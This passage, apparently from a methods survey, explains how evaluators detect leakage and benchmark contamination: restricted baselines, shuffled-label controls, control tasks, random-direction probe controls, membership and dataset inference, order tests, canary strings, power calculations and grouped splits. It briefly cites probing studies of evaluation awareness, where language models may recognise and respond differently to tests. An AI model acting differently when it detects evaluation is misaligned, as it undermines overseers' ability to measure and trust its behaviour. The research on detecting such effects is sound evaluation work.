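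Galal found the fault only by reading the columns as text, because the usual software converts "0" and "0.0" to the same number. Six standard classifiers trained according to the instructions reached accuracies between 0.99998 and 1. Galal included one of them, naive Bayes, as a check because it is too simple for the task. If even a weak model is perfect, the inputs probably contain the label. With corrected data, the macro-F1 of naive Bayes (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 1.00 to 0.70, and the best model's fell to 0.95. The correction also removed duplicates and replaced long strings with summary features, so the difference between "0" and "0.0" may not account for the whole drop.

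A baseline can also use a property of the whole input. Grynets and colleagues tried to detect faulty descriptions of database code by their length alone. This gave a balanced accuracy of 0.88, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on sound and faulty descriptions. Three language models that read both the code and the description scored between 0.81 and 0.89. The benchmark's makers had created many of the faults by deleting information, which made the faulty descriptions shorter. The yes-or-no score therefore can't show whether the language models understood the code. They may have, since their findings included the right type of fault in 84 to 92 per cent of the faulty records.

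In the opposite test, the auditor removes one part and keeps the rest. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) represent each scientific paper as a graph of linked parts, such as claims, methods and results. When they hide a part, they also delete all its links. When they kept one type of link, a probe's AUROC rose from 0.8535 to 1.0000.

A weak result from a restricted baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of leakage, because two parts that look harmless separately may reveal the answer together. Suppose that W and the answer, Z, are the results of two fair coin tosses, and E records only whether they match. Neither W nor E alone gives any information about Z, but together they determine it.

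### When a baseline hides a leak

Auditors often ask whether a model can extract more than someone could guess from permitted information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the answer was misleading. In the privacy problem it studies, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings shouldn't reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a treatment for that condition.

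The diagnosis already says a lot about the tube. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88.05 per cent show a collapsed lung, compared with 10.91 per cent of the rest. Somebody who knows only the diagnosis can therefore rank patients by the likelihood of a tube with an AUROC of

1/2 + (0.8805 − 0.1091)/2 ≈ 0.886.

He et al. applied a standard method for erasing the tube information, then tried to recover it from the embeddings and reached an AUROC of 0.804. This is below 0.886, which suggests that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

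The leak shows up when patients with a tube are compared only with patients without one who have the same diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis doesn't help in that comparison, so chance is an AUROC of 0.5, but an attacker with the embeddings and the diagnosis reached 0.771. The overall AUROC did not show this because it compares every patient with a tube to every patient without one, and only about 20 per cent of those pairs share a diagnosis. The erasure had made the ranking worse in the other pairs, which lowered the overall figure.

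He and colleagues therefore recommend a conditional AUROC, calculated separately within each class w and then averaged:

AUROC_cond = Σ_w v_w · AUROC_w,

where the weight v_w is proportional to the number of positive-negative pairs in class w. They advise reporting each class too, since an average can hide a leak in one of them. Their medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. The same check is useful for hallucination detectors. If the topic of a question predicts whether the reply is correct, the auditor can compare correct and wrong replies within each topic.

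### Shuffled labels

A null control measures the score a procedure reaches after the real signal is removed, usually by shuffling the labels. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who reimplement published models, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining whenever a score looks too good. AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays well above that, there may be a leak or an error in the procedure.

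Which leaks the control can detect depends on how much of the procedure the auditor repeats. One of the checks in *bioLeak* shuffles the labels but keeps the predictions fixed. This tests only whether the score beats chance, so a leaking model passes easily. *bioLeak* describes the check as "diagnostic rather than dispositive" and combines it with searches for leaking columns and duplicates. To detect a selection leak, the auditor has to repeat the selection after each shuffle. The best of 80 useless layers will then score about 0.62 on 100 shuffled items, so a score of 0.62 on the real labels is no evidence of a useful layer.

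*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) follows this rule in a study of classifiers that read a language model's activations. When the researchers had tuned a classifier setting for a test, they repeated the tuning in each of 1,000 permutations. They also reassigned labels within each group of related examples, using the same mapping for the whole group, because shuffling individual rows would break up the groups and could make the null distribution too narrow.

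Small datasets need many shuffles because the scores vary widely. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests classifiers that diagnose dementia from recordings of brain activity. For Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls, the AUROC was 0.860 with the real labels, while 100 shuffles gave a mean of 0.507 and a standard deviation of 0.114. No shuffle did as well as the real labels, so p = 1/101, or 0.0099. For Alzheimer's disease against frontotemporal dementia, the AUROC with the real labels was 0.670, but p was 0.099, which means nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well.

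Shuffling the labels doesn't expose an input that contains the answer. If somebody shuffles the labels of Edge-IIoTset, "0" and "0.0" no longer match the classes, so accuracy falls to chance, as it would for a detector without the leak. The spread of the scores may still give a clue. Suppose a classifier's only input is a column that equals the true label. When it is trained on shuffled labels, it learns a slight positive or negative association between the column and the label by luck. Tested on the true labels, its AUROC is 1 if the association is positive and 0 if it is negative. The average over many shuffles is 0.5, but nearly every run gives an extreme score.

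The auditor can instead shuffle the labels at the source and then rebuild the inputs. A script that searches for the recorded answer, or replaces categories with average labels, will then write the shuffled labels into the inputs, and the score will stay above chance, which reveals the leak. This control still doesn't detect answers that were already in the text.

### Control tasks and selectivity

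A flexible probing classifier may do well because it has memorised its training items. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, a second task that can only be memorised. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag, so if "bank" gets the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

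The table gives their results, in per cent, for the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can also learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Most test words also occur in the training sentences, so the control measures how well a probe can exploit repeated inputs. The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe's accuracy on ELMo's second layer was 96.6 per cent, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

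*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later objected that the random task used to measure selectivity looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise a list of words and their tags. The paper suggests destroying the information in the activations instead. According to Belinkov, subsequent work found the two criteria almost equivalent. He also points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, which most probes for truth or deception try to detect.

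*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on how clearly the activations identify each word, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Low selectivity may be a sign of informative activations rather than an overly flexible probe.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 paper, adapts the idea to newer models. It trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state is. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success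 rate at each position but breaks the link to individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

An answer leak can increase a probe's selectivity, so high selectivity is not evidence against a leak. If a prompt states the true label, the probe's accuracy rises on the real task but not on the random one, and selectivity is the difference between the two.

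### Random directions

Many probes score each item by projecting its activations onto one direction. A natural control is to project them onto a random direction instead. Yen used this control on a probe that seemed to work almost perfectly.

Yen altered a year in each of a set of short biographies, then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split them into separate claims and correct any mistakes. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Yen wanted to know whether restoring a year involves the same internal conflict between text and memory as in NQ-Swap, a collection of question-answering passages with swapped answers. A probe trained only on NQ-Swap separated the restored claims from the copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28.

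Random directions also did well. At that layer, the middle 95 per cent of 1,000 random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. An AUROC of 0.09 is as informative as 0.91, because reversing the direction turns one into the other, so a result such as the probe's 0.79 at layer 23 is unremarkable. Probes trained on shuffled NQ-Swap labels were a weaker control, since the probe beat them at layers 23 and 25 but did not beat the random directions.

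A simple model shows why the range can be so wide. If the activations in both groups follow normal distributions with covariance Σ, and δ is the difference between their means, a direction u has

AUROC = Φ( uᵀδ / √(2uᵀΣu) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a random u, the product uᵀδ is as often negative as positive, so AUROC averages about 0.5. Its spread depends on how far apart the groups are relative to the variation within them. More test items will measure each AUROC more precisely but won't narrow that spread.

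Yen tested 21 layers and corrected for the number of attempts with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Only layer 28 stood out, and only under some ways of drawing the directions. Its corrected p-value was 0.02 when every direction was equally likely, 0.01 when the directions followed the variation in the NQ-Swap activations, and 0.15 when they followed the variation in the claims. A probe trained directly on the claims scored at least 0.98 at every layer, so the two groups were easy to tell apart anyway. The result at layer 28 may be real, but it is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than 0.98 suggests.

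The range of scores for random directions differs between comparisons. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports 0.81 for its probe and a mean of 0.48 for ten random directions, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With ten random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. The paper reports the probe's score at its best layer, so a fair control would also report each random direction at its best layer.

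Even when the average score is near 0.5, the auditor needs to know how far from 0.5 individual directions can score, because positive and negative directions cancel out in the average. Noël examined the prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used to choose their probes. The test prompts in that set are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovered a substantial part of the scores in two later studies.

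Using random directions, an auditor can see that two groups differ in many ways, but not whether the difference is a leak. The auditor can also miss a leak that affects only one narrow direction. Probing untrained copies of the network helps separate what the trained model computes from what the input already contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this by training probes on 100 randomly initialised versions of a model. If a prompt states the label, a probe can often find it even in a random network, because enough of the text passes through.

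### Planting the answer

A score near chance may mean that the answer is absent or that the probe is broken. In a positive control, the auditor plants the answer and checks that the score becomes almost perfect.

Pan (2026), in *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, used control tests to check a probe on a network that analyses particle collisions. The network has one branch for the physics and another for irrelevant variation between five artificially altered versions of the data. A probe on the second branch identified the version with an accuracy of 0.247, barely above the chance level of 0.2. Shuffling the labels gave 0.200. Adding an explicit code for the version gave 1.0, so the probe could read the version when the information was plainly there. Pan also checked that the branch had not collapsed to a constant, which would have made a low score meaningless.

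An explicit code is easy to read, so this control doesn't show that the probe would detect a weak or scattered signal. Planting signals of different strengths gives a better idea of what an audit can miss. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) tests its own audit software this way. The software detected all the faults planted across 675 scenarios and raised no false alarms in 330 legitimate variants. In a separate test, altering 1 per cent of the relevant pairs moved the measured value by 0.004, and larger alterations moved it further.

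Rabby and Auer used a positive control to explain a complete failure. They trained a Graph-JEPA, a network that predicts a hidden part of a graph from the rest, on 57,903 scientific papers. They then hid one part of a paper and used the network's prediction to search for it among the corresponding parts of all the papers. If r is the rank of the right one among N candidates, the number of bits recovered is

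B = (1/N) log₂(N!) − E[log₂ r],

which is zero for random ranking and 14.379 for a perfect search. The network recovered 0.00 bits, although a probing classifier could identify a paper's field from its activations with an accuracy of 0.871.

To check that the hidden parts could be found and that the scoring program worked, Rabby and Auer trained a simpler predictor on the original text embeddings and put it through the same evaluation. It recovered 14.220 of 14.385 bits on a slightly larger set of papers, so the evaluation could detect the answer, and the fault lay with the network or its training. Before taking any measurements, they also ran 20 automatic checks, including tests that a perfect ranking gets the maximum and that a constant score gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

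They then tested whether copied phrases made the task too easy. BM25, a standard keyword search, recovered 14.335 bits. After they deleted every run of five words that the query shared with the right answer, BM25 still recovered 14.250 bits, so copied phrases were not the main reason for the high score. But parts of the same paper share so much vocabulary that a keyword search can match them, so even a perfect score on this task would be poor evidence of scientific reasoning.

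### Which test exposes which leak

The last column gives a test that can come out clean even though the leak is present.

| Leak | Test that exposes it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer decides where the probe reads | Change the test labels and compare reading positions | Shuffled labels with the inputs left as they are |
| The test score decides the layer, threshold or run | Change the test labels and compare the settings | Shuffled labels without repeating the selection |
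| A forbidden field, such as an identifier, reaches the probe | Put a unique marker in every forbidden field | Change the test labels |
| One column, the layout or the length reveals the label | A baseline that receives only that part, read in its original form | Shuffled labels |
| The surrounding text states the label | Remove that text, or probe an untrained network | Control task |
| Information leaks among items of the same class | AUROC within each class | Comparison of the overall AUROC with a label-only baseline |
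| The probe memorises inputs that recur | Control task | Change the labels in the test file only |
| Related records occur in training and test data | Compare random with grouped cross-validation | Exact matching |
| The two groups differ in many irrelevant ways | Random directions, with their full range | The average score of random directions |
| The probe is too weak to find a leaked answer | Plant the answer at several strengths | Any test that relies on the probe's score |

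## What can be concluded when the training data cannot be inspected?

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it the way auditors searched Olmo 3's. They can only examine the finished model for signs that its training data contained the test items.

### Loss on a single text

The usual sign is how well the model predicts a text. For a text x of n tokens, the loss is

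L(x) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is low if the model gives each token a high probability. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The simplest method, as *Win-k* (2025) describes it, relies on models typically having a lower loss on texts from their training data, and compares the loss with a threshold.

A sentence made of stock phrases also has a low loss, whether or not the model trained on it. Evaluators can correct for this by training other models and using them to estimate how predictable the text is in itself. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls the best-known version, the likelihood-ratio attack, the gold standard for precision, but it can require hundreds of extra models, which is impractical for a large language model.

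Methods that need less compute do badly in a fair test. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested whether they could distinguish texts that Pythia language models had already been trained on from texts in the same collection that the models had not yet seen. It used versions of the models saved shortly before the end of their first pass through the training data. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no method had an AUROC significantly above 0.5, the level of chance.

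These methods need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses only the model's replies. It gives the model the beginning of a text, collects several continuations and measures how many word sequences they share with the real continuation. More recent models such as GPT-4o were harder to test this way.

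### Adding up weak signals

A benchmark auditor can test a dataset as a whole, because a signal too weak to classify one question may still be detectable in the average over a thousand. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three such methods in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with a reference set that the model has not trained on, and tests whether the suspect items look more like training data. The two sets must come from the same distribution. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates the reference set by training a small language model on some of the texts and having it write new endings for the others. CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of each item. This usually helps a model predict an unfamiliar dataset but not one it trained on, so CoDeC reports the share of items on which prediction gets worse.

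The table shows how many verdicts were correct in two settings where the training data are known. The last row is for a rule that always answers "not trained on".

| Method | Pythia, samples of its training collection | OLMo 2, parts of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
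| Always "not trained on" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

On OLMo 2, LLM Dataset Inference did worse than the fixed answer. It correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also flagged the training questions of two benchmarks that OLMo 2 had not trained on. The reference set for each benchmark was its test questions, which can differ from the training questions in difficulty or style. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 of 15 cases, only one more than the fixed answer would have been.

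CoDeC flagged all 32 Pythia samples, so it couldn't distinguish the training part of a collection from the test part. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text for its generator to learn to imitate, and a classifier that read only the text could tell the generated endings from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Training the generator on nearly all the available text raised the number of correct verdicts from 12 to 23 out of 32.

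Zarzecki and colleagues also tested medical and Polish models. Across all 25 models, 201 of 335 verdicts (60 per cent) were correct, and the rest were wrong or inconclusive.

### Leaks in the detectors' own tests

A contamination detector also has to be tested on texts labelled as seen or unseen in training. If the two groups come from different sources, their topic or style reveals the label, as prompt layout did in tests of evaluation awareness. The detector can then score well without measuring anything about the model's training.

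Auditors can use a restricted-input baseline, which reads only the texts, to check whether seen and unseen texts can be told apart without the model. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, applied this check to six channels in an early audit, where each channel was one model paired with a set of seen and unseen texts. All six failed because the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and the baseline separated them with AUROCs of about 0.95. For later audits, they split one collection at random and trained the model further on one half. The baseline's AUROC then fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, which is close to chance.

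WikiMIA, a standard test set for membership inference, has the same fault. Its seen texts are older than its unseen ones. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found that a text-only classifier separates them with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86.

A different leak affects detectors that flag images or documents from classes a model was not trained on. Developers fit such a detector to examples of the familiar classes, and it flags inputs that lie far from them. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a benchmark of scanned documents. The benchmark split treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but both the model's training data and the detector's fitting data included memos. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, and the scoring counted this as an error. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC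 rose to 0.911.

This leak can be recognised by two results together. A classifier trained with labels separates the supposedly unfamiliar class almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95, because the model has learned to tell that class apart. Detectors fitted without those labels fail, and even the best has an AUROC below 0.65. In a test with four image models, a rule that required both results found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

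Twenty of the clean cases used the same models and classes as the leaks, and differed only in leaving the class out of the detector's fitting data. All 20 passed, although the models had trained on those classes. The fingerprint therefore shows that a trained class is still in the fitting data, but not whether a model trained on a class.

The one false alarm came from a model trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images. The two collections have overlapping categories, so detecting the unfamiliar images is hard even without a leak. This was also the only pair the rule flagged among 24 standard combinations. The 52 test cases reuse four models, so the error rates are less certain than they would be with 52 independent cases.

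### The order of the items

A benchmark can also serve as its own reference. Suppose a file lists its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that didn't train on the file has no reason to give that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that did may have memorised which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

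1. Divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items.
2. Compute the log-probability that the model gives each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the log-probability of the published order.
5. Test whether the differences are above zero on average across the blocks.

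The test was tried on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training text included ten small test sets. It detected all seven sets that occurred ten or more times and none of the three that occurred once. In a further experiment, reliable detection required about four copies.

The test keeps false alarms at the chosen rate only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. Numbered questions or neighbouring duplicates make the published order more probable for any model, whether or not it trained on them. As a control, Oren and colleagues ran the test on a model trained only on biomedical papers and found no significant results on seven benchmarks. For MMLU, a collection of 57 tests, they dropped 14 files that the test flagged in models known not to have trained on them.

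An audit of widely used public models found little evidence of contamination. The clearest sign was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline given how many tests the audit included. The method detects verbatim copies of the test file, so it can miss a model that trained on paraphrases, on a reordered file or on single questions scattered across web pages.

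### Planted strings

Benchmark developers can make leakage easier to detect by planting a unique canary string in the benchmark's files before publication. A string with 16 random hexadecimal digits has 16¹⁶ possible values, so a single guess is right with probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on text containing it. That text may not have included the questions, since a web page might quote the string alone. A model can also train on copies of the questions after somebody has removed the string.

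This works only for benchmarks that were released with a canary. According to Braun, BIG-bench has one, but ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU don't.

The verdict also depends on how the auditor measures recall. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained a model until it could reproduce 20 text canaries, then trained it on other data to see whether it forgot them. They mainly measured the average loss on the first 20 tokens of the target text.

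After training on tasks about screenshots, this measure hardly changed, but the model failed to reproduce a canary in 7 of 60 attempts. The measure left out the 24th token, the last part of the secret, where the loss had risen. After training on refusals of harmful requests, the measure rose, although the model still reproduced every canary. About 99 per cent of that rise came from the ordinary words before the secret. Fan and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, and all the cases come from one model, so they show that the measures can give conflicting results but not how often. Fan and colleagues recommend measuring the loss on the whole secret and checking whether the model can reproduce it.

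### Traces in the activations

Training might leave traces in a model's activations that don't appear in its output. A researcher can look for them by training a probing classifier to separate suspect items from reference items. Braun reports that an earlier probe of this kind had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, where the two groups can be told apart from the text alone. On models that others had deliberately contaminated, where the seen and unseen items were comparable, its AUROC was only 0.540 for a benchmark inserted once and 0.519 for one inserted twice.

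Braun designed a stricter procedure that reads the activations before the answer appears, because activations computed after the answer can reveal whether the question is easy for the model. The procedure also needs a correction for differences in wording between the two groups of questions. Subtracting the accuracy of a text-only classifier didn't work. In simulations without contamination, the false-alarm rate of one such measure rose from 3 to 99 per cent as the classifier received more features.

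The final version instead looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Its statistic is

T = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − B_ℓ),

where A_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer ℓ when it separates suspect from reference items, and B_ℓ is its accuracy when it separates two groups of reference items that differ in wording. The weights w_ℓ add up to zero, so an advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out.

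The procedure found nothing in four comparisons of Pythia's training texts with held-out texts from the same collection. Braun then tested models that Oren and colleagues had trained 7 or 50 times on part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. The unseen items were the rest of the same file, which had been split at random.

One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, but that test was for 7 copies, and 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. The values B_ℓ are estimates, and in every test their contribution to T varied more than T did when the labels were shuffled. Accounting for this raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reports no detection.

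The activation probe looks for a linear signal that changes with depth. It did not find one, but the order test had detected the 50 copies of PIQA with a p-value too small for the program to represent. The probe's failure therefore shows only that it was not sensitive enough, not that the model had retained nothing.

### How many items an audit needs

Shihab and colleagues calculate how much contamination a test can detect. Let α be the share of benchmark items that were in the training data, m the number of items tested and f the detector's score, such as the loss. The detector's efficacy is the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores:

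e = |E₁[f] − E₀[f]| / σ₀.

If a share α of the items was seen in training, the average score shifts by αeσ₀. The average score on m unseen items has a standard deviation of σ₀/√m, so the shift is αe√m standard deviations. Doubling the share of seen items therefore increases the shift, measured in standard deviations, as much as testing four times as many items.

The efficacy e of any score computed from the outcomes also has an upper limit, ρ. Here ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over unseen items, where r is the probability of an outcome for a seen item divided by its probability for an unseen one. If training leaves no trace in what the auditor can observe, ρ is zero and no number of items is enough.

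A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises an alarm at 1.645 standard deviations. To exceed that level 80 per cent of the time, the shift has to be another 0.841 standard deviations, or 2.486 in total. The smallest detectable share is therefore

α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 1,000 items, the smallest detectable share is 2.486/(0.5 × 31.6) = 0.157, or about 16 per cent. Detecting a share of 5 per cent would take (2.486/(0.05 × 0.5))², or about 9,900 items. The table gives the smallest detectable share for other values.

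| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

For normally distributed scores with equal spread, an efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64. An AUROC of 0.52, which is closer to the results of fair membership inference tests, corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.07. At that efficacy, a test on 1,000 items would have less than 80 per cent power even if the model had trained on all of them.

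The table also assumes that the auditor knows the exact average score of unseen items. If the auditor estimates that average from n₀ unseen items, the auditor must replace m with 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). With 1,000 benchmark items and 250 unseen ones, the replacement value is 200, and the smallest detectable share at an efficacy of 0.5 rises from 16 to 35 per cent.

How well a leak can be detected depends on its form. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model further on text that included four copies of each of up to 200 questions. Compared with the same training without the questions, the gap between seen and unseen questions was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies with answers, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. Copies of the answers alone produced no measurable gap. The researchers tested the model right after this training, so the questions would probably be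 harder to detect if they had appeared early in a long training run.

### Where the formula failed

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula by using it to calculate how many items are needed to detect an exposed share of 20 per cent with 80 per cent power. For the nine channels that passed the text-only check and the other validity checks, it gave between 14 and 72 items. With that many items, the actual power was between 1 and 74 per cent. The formula typically gave about 60 per cent of the number of items needed.

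Efficacy was mostly similar when measured on different parts of the data, so an inaccurate efficacy estimate wasn't the main problem. The likely causes are that averages over so few items don't closely follow a normal distribution, and that the actual test was more conservative than the formula assumes. The study didn't separate these two causes.

A simulation worked better than the formula. It repeatedly draws scores from calibration items known to be seen or unseen, runs the actual test on them at each possible sample size, and confirms the chosen size on calibration items it has not yet used. In eight channels, this gave a power of between 79 and 92 per cent. Six of them reached the target, and the other two were too close to it to tell whether they had. In the ninth, the simulation produced no recommended size, whereas the formula had recommended 22 items, which gave a power of 1 per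 cent.

The failures all occurred at small sample sizes, so they don't show that the figure of 9,900 items is equally far off. In three earlier runs, the formula predicted that 208 to 371 items would be needed, and each prediction fell within the range found to contain the required number. Those runs had only 400 distinct items, so the larger samples repeated some of them.

### What a negative result permits one to say

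"No contamination found" can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test was too weak. To make the result useful, an auditor has to state what the test would probably have detected. With an efficacy of 0.5, 1,000 items and a large unseen reference set, the auditor could write, "If the model had trained on 16 per cent or more of these items in the form we used for calibration, this test would have detected it about 80 per cent of the time." A test calibrated on exact copies doesn't support the same claim about paraphrases.

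A score can be inflated even if the audit finds no leak. Suppose a model would score 70 per cent without the leak, on both the leaked items and the rest. If 15.7 per cent of the items leaked, the leak could raise the overall score by up to 0.157 × 0.30, or 4.7 percentage points, and the audit would still miss it one time in five.

Oren and colleagues similarly say that their non-significant results aren't direct evidence that a model is clean, but that their experiments make it unlikely that the public models were trained on most of the test sets more than 2 to 10 times. That inference assumes that those models memorise the order of examples in a file as readily as the model they trained, which saw only 20 billion tokens.

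Zarzecki and colleagues' evidence does not justify their inference that Google's Gemma 3 models were probably not trained on GSM8K's training questions. LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag these models, and the models had low CoDeC scores. But LLM Dataset Inference had also missed the training questions of a medical benchmark in all seven medical models tested, and nobody had measured how well either method detects known training data in Gemma 3.

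Outsiders usually can't measure the efficacy, because they have no texts known to be in a closed model's training data. They can still report the smallest detectable share for several assumed values, but they can't say which value applies.

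## How is a clean boundary between training and test built and kept?

Outsiders can't choose what a closed model trained on, but evaluators who collect their own data can keep training and test data separate from the start. They have to decide what the score should measure before they can group records correctly. They also have to split the data before fitting any scaling step, because scaling fitted on all the rows carries information from the test set into training.

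### The claim decides what stays together

*The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project to recognise songs in live recordings. Each row of the data held a pair of performances, and no row was in both training and test. But performance A could be in the training pair (A, B) and the test pair (A, C). One concert could also exist as a purchased download, an audience member's recording and a compressed copy, all with different hashes.

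All recordings of a performance have to be in the same set, either training or test, if the claim is that the classifier recognises a song in a performance it has never heard. If the claim is about concerts it has never heard, all the songs from a concert have to be in the same set, because they share a venue, a sound mix and the tuning of the instruments.

Probes of world models also require a choice of what unit to split the data by. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts, and researchers probe its internal states for physical quantities such as position or velocity. The data come from simulator runs, called episodes, that each contain many frames. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first split such data by frame, and a velocity probe reached an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting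 the average. Neighbouring frames look almost the same and have almost the same velocity, and with a random 80/20 split, about 96 per cent of test frames have at least one of their two neighbours in training.

The team attributed the whole 0.86 to this leak and switched to splitting by episode. With the new split, probes that read one frame from four released models had an R² just below zero for velocity, while position probes on the same states reached 0.94 to 0.98. This fits the paper's argument that a single frame without motion blur can't show speed. The paper doesn't compare the two splits on the same model, so it's unclear exactly how much the leak inflated the score.

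Episode-level splits have become common in this field. *LeHami* (2026) splits simulated pendulum episodes 70/15/15 before cutting them into overlapping clips, checks that no episode number occurs in two parts, and balances rod length across the parts. *WorldGuide* (2026) also splits by episode, in cross-validation with nine-frame windows. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) puts 80 per cent of episodes in training, trains a control on shuffled targets with the same split, and reports each probe's error as a percentage of the control's.

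### Linking records into components

After choosing the group to match the claim, the evaluator links any two records that have the same input, are near-duplicates or share a source. Records that can be reached from one another by following links form a connected component, and the evaluator puts each whole component in either training or test. The table shows this for six records.

| Record | Links | Component | Side |
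|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near-duplicate of B | 1 | Training |
| B | Near-duplicate of A, same source as C | 1 | Training |
| C | Same source as B | 1 | Training |
| D | Same source as E | 2 | Test |
| E | Same source as D | 2 | Test |
| F | None | 3 | Training |

Suppose examples A and B have nearly identical inputs, and B and C come from the same source. All three then belong on the same side of the split, even though nothing links A and C directly. A split that grouped examples only by source could put A in the test set and B in training.

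*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, reports that 75% of test images have a member of their own group in training under a random split, and none do under the grouped split. The second result shows that the code kept groups whole, but the groups themselves could still be wrong. The benchmark forms each group by taking one image as a centre and adding every ungrouped image whose 64-bit fingerprint differs from the centre's by at most six bits. Two images only two bits apart can therefore land in different groups if one is six bits from the centre and the other is eight. Grouping by connected components would keep them together, but it can also link images into long chains.

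*Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (Araz, Lizarraga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain in records of which songs reuse parts of older ones. When the team split these records at random, 54 per cent of the test songs also occurred in the training or validation data. Keeping each connected component on one side of the split would have prevented this, but one component contained about 94,000 of the 170,000 songs, because some 2,000 songs reuse a single drum break and many of those also reuse other songs. The team broke up this component by removing the songs that reuse several others, which were 23 per cent of all songs. They call the result "leakage-aware rather than leakage-free" because they kept 198 small components that descend from removed songs.

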